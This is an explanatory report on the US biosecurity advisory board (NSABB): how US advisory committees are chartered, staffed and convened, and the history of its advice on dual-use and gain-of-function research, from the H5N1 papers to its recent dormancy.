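# Standing expert advisory bodies on dual-use research and AI misuse: what they are asked to do, why they fall dormant and how they are revived

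## What is a standing advisory body on dual-use research?

A standing advisory body on dual-use research is a group of outside experts with a continuing mandate to advise a government on research that someone could use to cause harm. The best documented example is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government created in 2004 to advise it on the life sciences. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical research agency, hosts the board and calls its meetings. The secretary of NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), appoints the members. An agency that hosts, pays for and convenes a body in this way is called its sponsor.

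### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research serves a legitimate purpose but yields results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, an early charter of the board (NSABB), confined the term to biological research that could be misused against public health or national security. For example, vaccine designers need data on which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, but a person who wanted to build a more dangerous virus could learn from the same data. Specialists call this an information hazard, because the danger lies in the spread of true information and does not require anything to leak from a laboratory. In late 2024 the government gave the NSABB a charge, or formal question, on how to limit risks of this kind from biological datasets and computational models, including AI models. The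 text of the charge appears on the board's official page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial, but a small subset is disputed because it could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that in 1997 the H5N1 strain of bird flu passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong, with no evidence that it then spread from person to person. A virologist might alter such a virus to find out which genetic changes would let it spread between people, in the hope of recognising those changes early if they arise in nature. The experiment would also create a more dangerous virus, which could escape by accident or which someone could release on purpose. Only deliberate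 release counts as misuse, but the NSABB's remit also covers accidents.

### Why governments ask outsiders

An official judging whether an experiment of this kind is worth its risk has to know what the altered virus might do, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and how easily a stranger could repeat the work from the published paper. Few officials know these things, and the people who do are mostly working scientists, whose grants and careers may depend on the decision. The government is not neutral either, since HHS both funds and conducts pathogen research. Technical knowledge also does not settle the matter. GAO found broad consensus that the research carries risks, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

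Advisory boards usually include members from outside science to offset the scientists' own stake in the research. The NSABB's charter lets the secretary choose members from fields such as virology and epidemiology, but also from law enforcement, intelligence, export controls and scientific publishing, and to represent the public's perspective. The scientists' stake still shaped the board from the start. Miller (2004) reported in *Biosecurity a no-show* that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had proposed the board as a form of self-policing, meant to forestall harsher government measures such as classifying research. A critic can fairly object that a board with that origin has a reason to find light rules sufficient.

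### Advising, reviewing cases and deciding

Discussions of these bodies often conflate three jobs. One is advising on policy, which means recommending general rules. The NSABB does this when, for instance, the White House asks it whether the official list of dangerous pathogens and experiment types still covers the right research.

Case review means examining one proposed experiment at a time. HHS has long had an internal process for proposals that involve enhanced pandemic pathogens. The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-science research adds outside reviewers. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility and the undermining of vaccines, according to a summary by Clemson University (2026). A project that might meet the definition can receive funding only after an independent third-party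 review body (ITPRB) has reviewed it and made a recommendation, according to the policy text from ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency within HHS.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), advisory committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and the president or a federal officer decides what the government will do. Congress can make exceptions. Two bills from March 2025 would have created an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research, a power the NSABB does not have.

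The difference between advising on policy and reviewing individual projects matters most when a body stops meeting. Without a policy board, laboratories continue to work under the existing rules, and few people outside the field may notice. But when funding depends on a project review, applicants notice within weeks because their projects are delayed.

### Standing bodies and one-off panels

A standing advisory body keeps its mandate, sponsor and, in principle, its membership between one charge and the next, whereas a one-off panel dissolves after answering a single question. One example of a one-off panel is the "Blue Ribbon Panel" whose May 2017 report on the 2014 smallpox virus incident on the NIH campus is listed on the NSABB's page. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences often do similar work for the government under contract. FACA excludes them from its definition of an advisory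 committee and imposes separate conditions, chiefly that an agency may not use advice from a committee it manages or controls.

### The life of a US committee

FACA applies to nearly every group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice, provided that at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the system. Its rule, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), recognises four ways to create a committee. Committees required by statute or ordered by presidential directive are non-discretionary, meaning that the agency head has no choice about their existence. The agency head may end discretionary committees, which Congress has only authorised or an agency has created under its general powers. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted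 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023, of which statutes required 58 percent and presidential directives 3 percent.

Discretionary committees are harder to establish. The agency must consult GSA and show in writing that the committee is essential to agency business and that no other source in the government could supply the advice. It must make this case again at every renewal and summarize what the committee has accomplished, which is difficult if the committee has not met.

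However it was created, a committee may not meet or take any action until the sponsor has filed a charter with the agency head and the responsible committees of Congress. The charter sets out the committee's authority, duties, expected cost and likely number of meetings. The NSABB's charter of April 2024 estimates that running the board takes $147,127 a year, plus one fifth of one employee's time. Filing a charter does not ensure that a committee has members or meets. HHS created the NSABB in March 2004, but months later Miller found that it had no members or professional staff in place and had not met. The earliest meeting on NIH's list took place on 30 June 2005.

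A charter lasts two years, after which the sponsor has to renew it. Renewal is normally just paperwork. For example, NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018), which covered the NSABB, was a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette.

FACA calls for a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions, but it gives the sponsor wide latitude over who sits on a given board. Some committees include representatives, who speak for an industry or another interest. The NSABB's voting members serve as special government employees, a part-time status that subjects them to conflict-of-interest law and obliges them to give their own judgement. The secretary may appoint up to 25 voting members for overlapping terms of up to four years. Officials from at least eight departments and offices, including Defense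 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sit with them but do not vote.

Every committee has a designated federal officer, a government employee who must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and who may adjourn it if they judge that to be in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except on committees that advise the president. Experts on the NSABB therefore cannot convene on their own, even if they think a question is urgent. FACA sets no minimum number of meetings. Under the NSABB's charter, meetings take place "on an as-needed basis" at the officer's call, with about three expected a year.

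Congress can set stronger requirements for meetings. Stuessy and Marchsteiner give the example of the advisory council on employee benefit plans, which by law must meet at least four times a year. On a federal pay committee, any five members can force a special meeting with a written request.

FACA does not set a quorum. The NSABB's charter sets it at a majority of the appointed members who are eligible to vote, so vacant seats are not counted. NIH's most recent roster names a chair and four other voting members, so three people would make a quorum on a board designed for 25. Empty seats therefore do not stop the board from acting, although they narrow the expertise behind its advice.

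Meetings are open to the public by default. The sponsor must announce each one in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead (15 days until GSA revised its rule in December 2025). It can give shorter notice for urgent business, as NIH (2024) did for the NSABB's meeting of 21 November 2024, saying that the board had a new charge of vital importance to consider. The agency head may close all or part of a meeting, but must give reasons in writing and rely on a specific exemption in the federal open-meetings law. A committee that has held a closed meeting must give the public a summary of its activities at least once a year. Closed meetings are useful to a board on dual-use research because a frank discussion of how an experiment could help an attacker may itself be an information hazard. Working groups can also prepare material in private, as long as the full board deliberates on it before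 any advice goes to the government.

The sponsor may ignore the advice. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing. FACA imposes no such duty when a committee advises an agency, as the NSABB does.

### What a statute protects

The NSABB belongs to the 58 percent. Under the law that governs it, which FindLaw reproduces, the HHS secretary "shall establish" the board. That wording protects the board because an executive order cannot terminate a committee that Congress requires, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains. Presidents can order agencies to cut their discretionary committees, as they did in 1993, 2019 and 2025. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation closed 12 advisory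 committees and kept five because statutes required them, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Agencies Closing Science Advisory Committees*.

A statute does much less to keep the board working. The two-year charter requirement still applies, and GSA classes a permanent statutory committee without an approved charter as "administratively inactive", which means it cannot do any business until it has one. Unless a statute or directive provides otherwise, whoever appointed the members can dismiss them at will, and McKenzie describes how the administration dismissed the members of two boards at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2025. Someone also has to fill the seats as terms end. The National Biodefense Science Board, a sister body that Congress also requires, was advertising for members in October and November 2026, as ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board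 (NBSB)* shows. Even with a charter and a full membership, a board cannot meet until its federal officer calls a meeting.

### The states of a body

"Inactive" can therefore describe several situations, and they need different remedies.

| State | What it means | What has to happen before the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The body has a current charter and members, and it meets | The federal officer calls the meeting and gives notice |
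| Dormant | The body exists in law but does not meet | The same, after the sponsor has filled any seats it needs to fill |
| Lapsed | The body has no current charter | The sponsor files a new charter |
| Terminated | The sponsor, the president or the legislature has formally ended the body | Someone with the authority to do so establishes it again |
| Reconvened | The body meets again after a dormant period, with old members or new ones | It is active once more |

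Dormancy is the hardest of these to see from outside. A dormant board can still have a valid charter, a web page and a list of members. FACA sets no minimum number of meetings, so a sponsor can leave its board idle without violating that law. The NSABB did not meet between May 2017 and January 2020.

A discretionary committee terminates when its charter runs out, and the agency has to justify it afresh to bring it back. When a permanent statutory committee's charter runs out, the law still requires the committee, but nobody is carrying out that duty. The NSABB appears to be in that position now. NIH filed the board's last known charter on 7 April 2024, for two years, and the board's page showed no renewal as of September 2026.

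## Did the US biosecurity board's advice change policy?

The NSABB changed US policy, mostly by supplying the wording for rules that other pressures brought about. Federal officials wrote the board's definition of dual-use research of concern into the rules for federal grants, and later did the same with its test for which pathogens need extra review. Both times they acted only after a crisis, which in the case of the definition came almost five years after the board proposed it.

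Even when a rule follows the board's advice, officials might have written much the same text without the board, especially if members of Congress were demanding action. The history of each charge therefore has to include other pressures for the same policy.

### The Fink report and the first charter

A US National Academies committee chaired by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the board. The committee met between April 2002 and January 2003 and released its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, on 8 October 2003. Most people call it the Fink report, and the printed edition is dated 2004.

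The Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research* lists seven kinds of experiment that the committee said should be reviewed before they began: those that would defeat a vaccine, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted these reviews done by the biosafety committees that universities already ran under NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. Scientists and journals would keep deciding for themselves what to publish, and a new national board would advise on policy and particular cases.

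The government took up the idea of a board 148 days after the report came out, when HHS secretary Tommy Thompson announced the NSABB on 4 March 2004. HHS (2004) presented the board as the first step in a government-wide effort. The board first met nearly 16 months after the announcement.

*Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a report for Congress, lists twelve duties in the board's first charter. The board was to write criteria for identifying dual-use research, guidelines for overseeing it, and advice on a code of conduct for scientists. It could also give guidance on specific experiments that raised a new kind of problem, and advise an institution, at its request, after a local committee had rejected a proposal. The current charter does not list either of these tasks. In February 2022 the board's chair, Gerald Parker, told a member that the board did not need to examine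 individual grants, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2022).

The board's first review, within months of its first meeting, probably had no effect except to add an editorial to a journal. Researchers, several of them federal employees, had reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and *Science* was about to publish their paper in October 2005. The HHS secretary asked the board for advice. The members agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks and recommended an accompanying editorial on biosecurity, which the journal ran. Donald Kennedy, its editor-in-chief, complained of an "11th-hour intervention". As Shea recounts, the heads of two federal health agencies had already looked at the paper and favoured publication, and Kennedy wrote that he would have published it against the board's advice unless the government had classified it.

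### The oversight framework and the policies of 2012 and 2014

The board spent much more of its time designing a general system of oversight. It set up a working group in July 2006, and the group presented a draft in April 2007 (minutes in NSABB, 2007). The board published the framework later that year.

The framework defined "dual use research of concern" as research that someone could reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably, because a large share of biology might help an attacker indirectly.

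Under the framework, researchers would assess their own work first and their institutions would follow up, using federal guidelines. Shea explains that a broad definition catches more of the dangerous work but creates more to review, and that local assessment spreads this burden over many people. Critics answered that researchers and universities have a stake in their own projects and would tend to be too permissive. In a July 2008 letter published by the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2008), university associations objected that the draft recommended sanctions for noncompliance without explaining what compliance was. They wrote that fear of liability could lead institutions to drop research or to report far too much of it.

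No government-wide rule followed until 29 March 2012, when officials released the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*. According to a footnote, the policy's definition derives from the board's. Officials added "information" to the products of concern and national security to the things at risk. They also raised the threshold by requiring the threat to be "significant" and have "broad potential consequences".

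They also narrowed the scope. The policy covered only experiments that involved one of 15 agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and that might produce one of seven effects. The list of effects came from the board's framework, which drew on the Fink committee's list. Compared with the Fink list, it drops weaponisation as such and adds making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct pathogen. Funding agencies, not researchers, had to find the projects, weigh the risks and work out a plan to reduce them. If no plan was adequate, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw the money.

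Bird flu explains the timing of the policy better than the board's framework does. NIH announced the board's advice on two bird flu papers on 20 December 2011 and mentioned in the same statement that the government was developing an oversight policy. The policy appeared 100 days later. *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported that Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, had given the White House until 31 March to explain why the board had considered the risks only after the scientists had finished the experiments. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributed the policy partly to "the urgency of the recent deliberations" and partly to a principle the board had long urged, that such research should be identified early.

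Some policy was therefore likely in 2012 even if the NSABB had never existed. The board mattered more to the policy's content, because officials in a hurry could use its definition and list of experiments and refer agencies to its 2007 framework for help with assessing risks. Without the board, they would probably have gone back to the Fink report, which offered a similar list. The policy's immediate effect was modest in any case. CIDRAP News, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that NIH had already reviewed its own projects and found fewer than 10 that needed further risk management.

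Review by research institutions, which the board had put at the centre of its framework, took longer still. Officials published a draft policy in February 2013 and the final version on 24 September 2014 (U.S. government, 2014). Compliance began a year later, as the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background* notes. HHS called institutional oversight "the critical component" of the system, reasoning that institutions know best what happens in their own laboratories. Institutions had to comply almost eight and a half years after the board's draft framework.

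The board's influence on policy is easier to trace on a narrower question. The government had asked it whether anyone could get round the controls on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most strictly, by synthesising them from ordered DNA. The board discussed draft recommendations in October 2006, according to the minutes in NSABB (2006). NSABB's *Dual Use Research and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, an official question-and-answer document, lists five policy actions that the government took in response to the board's recommendations. They include screening guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, clearer wording on synthetic genomes in the select agent rules, and a revision of NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. HHS issued the screening guidance in October 2010, four years after the draft advice.

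These actions are better evidence of influence than the 2012 policy because the government was not under pressure from a comparable crisis when it took them. However, the list of actions comes from the office that ran the board. It includes nothing about a code of conduct for scientists, although the board had also sent advice on one by October 2006.

### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011 the government sent the board two unpublished manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. With NIH funding, each group had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use because influenza affects them somewhat as it does people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60 percent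 of those known to have caught it had died.

The members unanimously advised that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. HHS agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. In an article of 31 January 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They argued that the result alone was enough to warn the world that such a virus might arise naturally.

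This advice depended on a secure system, not yet built, for sharing the omitted details with people who had a legitimate need. The government had promised one because public health laboratories would need the details to watch for dangerous mutations. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva to discuss the problem. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and that knowledgeable scientists could work out the omitted details because the methods were not new. They therefore judged redaction "not viable" for these two papers. They preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety. They also wanted researchers to extend a 60-day pause on such experiments that the scientists had announced on 20 January.

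At the end of February NIH asked the board to meet again. The members met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, where they read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's once he had clarified some scientific points.

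The split over Fouchier's paper began with a disagreement about what the revised manuscript showed. To the majority, the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets, so the data would not help an attacker in the near term. The minority thought the manuscript described viruses that spread between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as the parent strain. Kawaoka's paper worried the minority less because he had worked with less virulent strains.

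They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new, unpublished field data and thought that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information from places where the virus was circulating. The dissenters replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so focusing on these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

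The HHS secretary accepted the advice about three weeks later. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, repeated the majority's reasons almost unchanged. He added that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, over which the US board had no say. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

Both papers thus appeared with their methods, as they might have done if nobody had consulted the board. The journals and their peer reviewers had already noticed the danger, so some dispute was likely anyway. But a request for redaction from the agency that had funded the research would have influenced editors less than a unanimous vote by outside scientists. The vote delayed publication by several months, during which the authors revised their manuscripts, researchers paused their experiments and the government finished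 its policy. The secure sharing system, which the board again called a critical need in March, was not set up during the episode.

### Was the second meeting steered?

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, thought NIH had arranged the reversal. In a letter that *Science* and *Nature* obtained in April 2012, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) sets out the charges in detail. Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, which disclosed the connection.

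Osterholm complained that the experts who spoke on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and had a stake in the decision. He said that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had tested the claim that publication would help. He thought the security briefing had ignored the risk that careless scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. Osterholm predicted that the board would soon face the same question again, and reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation that was not in the manuscript. He saw a bias towards getting the government out of a difficulty but did not allege a sinister motive.

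Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, replied on 25 April that NIH had asked the board to judge revised papers, not to reconsider its earlier advice on the old ones (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said staff had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and had found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that officials from WHO and the Department of Agriculture had spoken for surveillance, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. She conceded that NIH was "naturally very interested" in the result but denied that there was any "right answer" (660 CityNews, *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, 2012).

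The evidence does not show that a different agenda would have produced a different vote. The WHO group had rejected redaction a month earlier, and Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so the revisions and new data clearly persuaded even a sceptic in part. Patterson's reply is weaker on the choice of experts. She answered the complaint about the lack of disinterested specialists by saying that the board's own members were experts, but few of them worked on the techniques in dispute. NIH had funded the research and also staffed the board and controlled the agenda, which would invite suspicion even if every official behaved impeccably.

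### The gain-of-function review and the 2017 guidance

As part of its March 2012 advice, the board asked the government for guidance on gain-of-function experiments, especially those that change how an animal virus spreads or which hosts it infects. Its members pointed out that no specific guidelines existed for such work on influenza. HHS met part of the request in February 2013 with special funding criteria for H5N1 experiments, but the government did not address gain-of-function work more generally until after another scare.

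After federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and sent out a bird flu sample contaminated with a deadlier strain in 2014, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a review of gain-of-function research on 16 October. The government paused new funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS before taking any advice. It then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity how to evaluate future proposals. NIH had dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members that July, Begley and Morgan reported for Reuters.

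The board met six times between October 2014 and May 2016 and drew on a contractor's study of risks and benefits and two public meetings at the National Academies. Its report of May 2016, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needs additional oversight. A project belonged to that subset if it could be expected to create a pathogen that was both likely to be capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. The board wanted a multidisciplinary federal review of such projects before they were funded.

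OSTP issued its guidance on 9 January 2017, about seven and a half months later, and told agencies to set up reviews of that kind. The guidance defines a "potential pandemic pathogen" by the same two properties in nearly the same words. HHS adopted its own review process in December 2017, and NIH then lifted the funding pause, 38 months after it began. Officials told the board in 2022 that the government had developed both the guidance and the HHS process with the board's input.

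One of the board's recommendations was that the government find ways to oversee this research regardless of who funded it, but the 2017 rules covered only federally funded research.

The funding pause made some new policy almost unavoidable, since the government had to either give the affected scientists a way to resume their work or refuse them permanently. The board contributed the threshold for review, which required both high transmissibility and high virulence and so kept the number of projects under review small. A different group might well have chosen another threshold, and the board itself did so a few years later.

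### The 2023 report, the 2024 policy and the executive order

In January 2020 the government asked the board how to balance security with openness about research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. COVID-19 interrupted the work almost at once. On 28 February 2022 NIH's acting director, Lawrence Tabak, widened the board's task to cover all the main policies on dual-use and gain-of-function research. NIH hoped to have an answer by the end of the year.

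Members were already dissatisfied with the existing rules. Mark Denison, a virologist at Vanderbilt University, told the meeting that the 2017 policy was inadequate because it exempted vaccine and surveillance work but did not address antiviral drugs. Others worried about going too far. Rachel Levinson, who now chairs the board, warned that difficult rules could put young scientists off the field. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, feared a "race to the bottom" if research moved to countries with weaker controls.

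The board met in January 2023 to consider its recommendations, and its report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, came out in March. The board advised the government to widen the 2016 threshold so that pathogens of moderate transmissibility or virulence could also qualify for review. It recommended merging the separate policies into one system and extending dual-use review from the 15 listed agents to any human, animal or plant pathogen that might acquire one of the seven dangerous effects.

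The White House released a new policy on 6 May 2024, about 14 months after the report. Officials adopted the single system, with one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. They lowered the threshold to include moderate disease. They expanded the list of agents but did not abolish it, presumably because a university can check a list far more easily than it can judge every pathogen individually. They also left most privately funded research outside the binding requirements.

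Here too the government would probably have acted without the board. The pandemic had made laboratory safety a political issue, and in 2022 White House staff were conducting their own policy review, which drew on several outside sources, including the board. The board influenced the details, above all the merger and the lower threshold.

On 5 May 2025, a day before agencies were due to begin applying the 2024 policy, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy and required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement took about 14 months. It came in July 2026 and included the funding ban and outside review described earlier.

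NIH lists no meeting of the NSABB after the one in November 2024 on its AI charge, so the order and the new policy both appeared without the board deliberating in public. This is the closest available test of what the government does without the board's advice. Officials still produced a policy, but they started from a ban, whereas the board had started from case-by-case review. Although the president discarded the board's latest advice, the order defines dangerous research by seven outcomes that match the seven effects in the 2012 policy almost word for word, and that list goes back to the board's first framework.

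### Critics and defenders

Critics have said since the board's first case that it gets involved too late, and its members largely agree. They wrote in March 2012 that people should deal with dual-use problems early in a project, before "a manuscript is ready for publication". The board sees an experiment only when an official brings it one, so it could not have followed that principle by itself. This dependence on officials also explains why critics call the board reactive. An avian flu manuscript, a run of laboratory accidents and a pandemic each led the government to ask the board for advice or to act on advice the board had already given.

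The complaint about privately funded work is stronger, because the problem remains. Shortly before the board's first meeting in 2005, a journal published a paper on how an attacker might contaminate the milk supply with botulinum toxin. HHS objected, but it had not funded the research and could not stop publication. Shea notes a similar gap abroad, since the reconstruction of the 1918 virus appeared in a US journal but part of its genetic sequence appeared in a British one. The board drew attention to private funding in 2016, but successive governments left most of that gap open. This was mainly a failure to act on the board's advice, although a board with its own powers might have done better.

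Defenders of the board can point first to the wording that the rules share with its advice. When White House officials explained the rules in 2022, they credited the board with helping to shape the definitions. Praise from a sponsor is weak evidence, but anyone can compare the borrowed text with the board's advice.

The public record may matter as much. The board met behind closed doors in March 2012, but anyone can read the vote, the majority's reasons and the minority's reply. If HHS had settled the question among its own staff, outsiders would probably have learned the decision but little about the arguments against it. The record also includes Osterholm's accusation, which an official with the same doubts could not have made so freely.

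The board's speed depended greatly on the kind of question. With a manuscript waiting, members answered the bird flu questions in about two months or less, and HHS responded within weeks. Policy questions took the board between one and three years. The government then took anywhere from seven months to almost five years to act, and was slowest when nothing in particular was pressing it to decide.

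| Charge | Advice | Government action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design oversight of dual-use research (first charter, March 2004) | Draft framework, April 2007 | Agency policy, March 2012; institutional policy, September 2014 | 37 months to advice; then 59 months to the first policy and 89 to the second |
| Assess the synthesis of select agents (working group formed by mid-2005) | Draft recommendations, October 2006 | Screening guidance for DNA suppliers, October 2010, and other changes | About 16 months to advice; then 4 years |
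| Review the 1918 influenza paper (2005) | Publish with an editorial | None needed; the journal published both in October 2005 | Review came just before publication |
| Review two bird flu papers (autumn 2011) | Withhold methods and details, December 2011 | HHS agreed and passed on the advice, 20 December 2011 | About 2 months to advice; then days |
| Review the revised bird flu papers (end of February 2012) | Publish both, 30 March 2012 | HHS agreed, April 2012 | 1 month to advice; then 3 weeks |
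| Advise on evaluating gain-of-function proposals (October 2014) | Report, May 2016 | OSTP guidance, January 2017; HHS process, December 2017 | 19 months to advice; then 7.5 months to guidance and 19 to the HHS process |
| Review the main biosecurity policies (January 2020, widened February 2022) | Report, March 2023 | Single policy, May 2024; order to revise or replace it, May 2025 | About 38 months to advice, or 13 from the wider charge; then 14 months |

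## When did the US biosecurity board fall silent, and what brought it back?

The NSABB met regularly until November 2012. Since then, five long gaps between meetings have taken up about three quarters of the time, and the latest appears to be ongoing. A run of laboratory accidents led to its return in 2014. Officials called it back in 2020, 2022 and 2024 because they were reviewing the government's rules or had just rewritten them.

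### The meeting record

NIH lists 28 board meetings in the 19.4 years between 30 June 2005 and 21 November 2024, or about 1.4 a year. At the three meetings a year expected under its charter, the board would have met 58 times. It met at least three times in only three fiscal years (October to September): 2006, 2009 and 2015. NIH lists no meetings in five others (2014, 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2024).

The board met less often after 2012. In the 7.4 years to 27 November 2012, it held 15 listed meetings, about two a year, and never went a full year without one. Over the next 12 years it held 13. Eight of those took place between October 2014 and May 2017, mostly while the board was working on gain-of-function research.

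NIH's list omits the closed meeting of 29 and 30 March 2012 on the revised bird flu papers, which both NSABB (2012) and NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) confirm. It also seems to omit a meeting from 2005. The minutes in NSABB (2005) record the chair welcoming people to the board's "third meeting" on 21 November 2005, but that meeting is only the second on NIH's list. The missing one was probably the review of the 1918 influenza papers, which NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* dates to September 2005. With both added, the board met 30 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Neither of the added meetings falls inside a long gap, but other closed sessions could be missing, and one held during a gap would shorten it.

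Members also work outside formal meetings. After the first bird flu manuscripts arrived in October 2011, members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH lists only one meeting for that autumn and winter, on 15 December. A gap in the list therefore means only that NIH recorded no formal meeting.

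The table covers every gap of more than a year.

| Gap | Length | What was happening | Known work between meetings | What ended the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2012 to 22 October 2014 | 23 months | Officials finished the rules for research institutions; federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples | No sign of any | The accidents, followed by a White House review of gain-of-function research |
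| 11 May 2017 to 23 January 2020 | 32 months | HHS set up its review process and NIH lifted the funding pause | Help with planning a workshop in September 2017 | A request to evaluate the 2017 rules |
| 23 January 2020 to 28 February 2022 | 25 months | COVID-19; a new president from January 2021 | Paused | The new administration's review of biosecurity policy |
| 27 January 2023 to 21 November 2024 | 22 months | The White House wrote and released a single oversight policy | Completion of the March 2023 report | A charge on AI and biological data, tied to the new policy |
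| Since 21 November 2024 | 24 months by early December 2026 | Executive order of May 2025; replacement policy of July 2026 | AI charge still listed as current, with no report published | No return listed as of September 2026 |

### The dismissals of July 2014

The first gap in the board's listed meetings was in its twentieth month when NIH replaced nearly half the members. The government had continued to make policy during the gap. NIH's *Notice of Charter Renewal* (2014) extended the board's charter in April 2014, so the board could legally meet that summer.

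On a Sunday night in July, the board's executive director, Mary Groesch, emailed 11 of the 23 members to say that a new slate would replace them. "This may come as welcome news!" she wrote. Two of the 11 told Begley and Morgan that they had received no warning.

Two days earlier, health officials had released the findings of an investigation into the mishandling of anthrax samples by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The investigators also disclosed that CDC scientists had accidentally contaminated samples of a mild bird flu virus with a highly pathogenic strain and shipped them in March to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where the virus killed every chicken exposed to it.

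A House subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on the CDC's lapses for that Wednesday. Fred Upton, the Republican chairman of the full committee, asked why the board had not met "in years" and why this was the time to dismiss so many of its experts. NIH replied that federal committees routinely rotate their members to bring in fresh and diverse perspectives, and that these members' terms had already been renewed several times.

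Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who was among the 11, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory". Another dismissed member was surprised that the dismissals included nearly everyone with experience of the H5N1 dispute and people known for speaking openly about biosafety. Those dismissed included Arturo Casadevall, who had co-written a 2012 editorial asking for a clear scientific rationale for experiments that make pathogens deadlier or more contagious, and Paul Keim, whose DNA analysis had helped investigators trace the 2001 anthrax letters to an Army laboratory.

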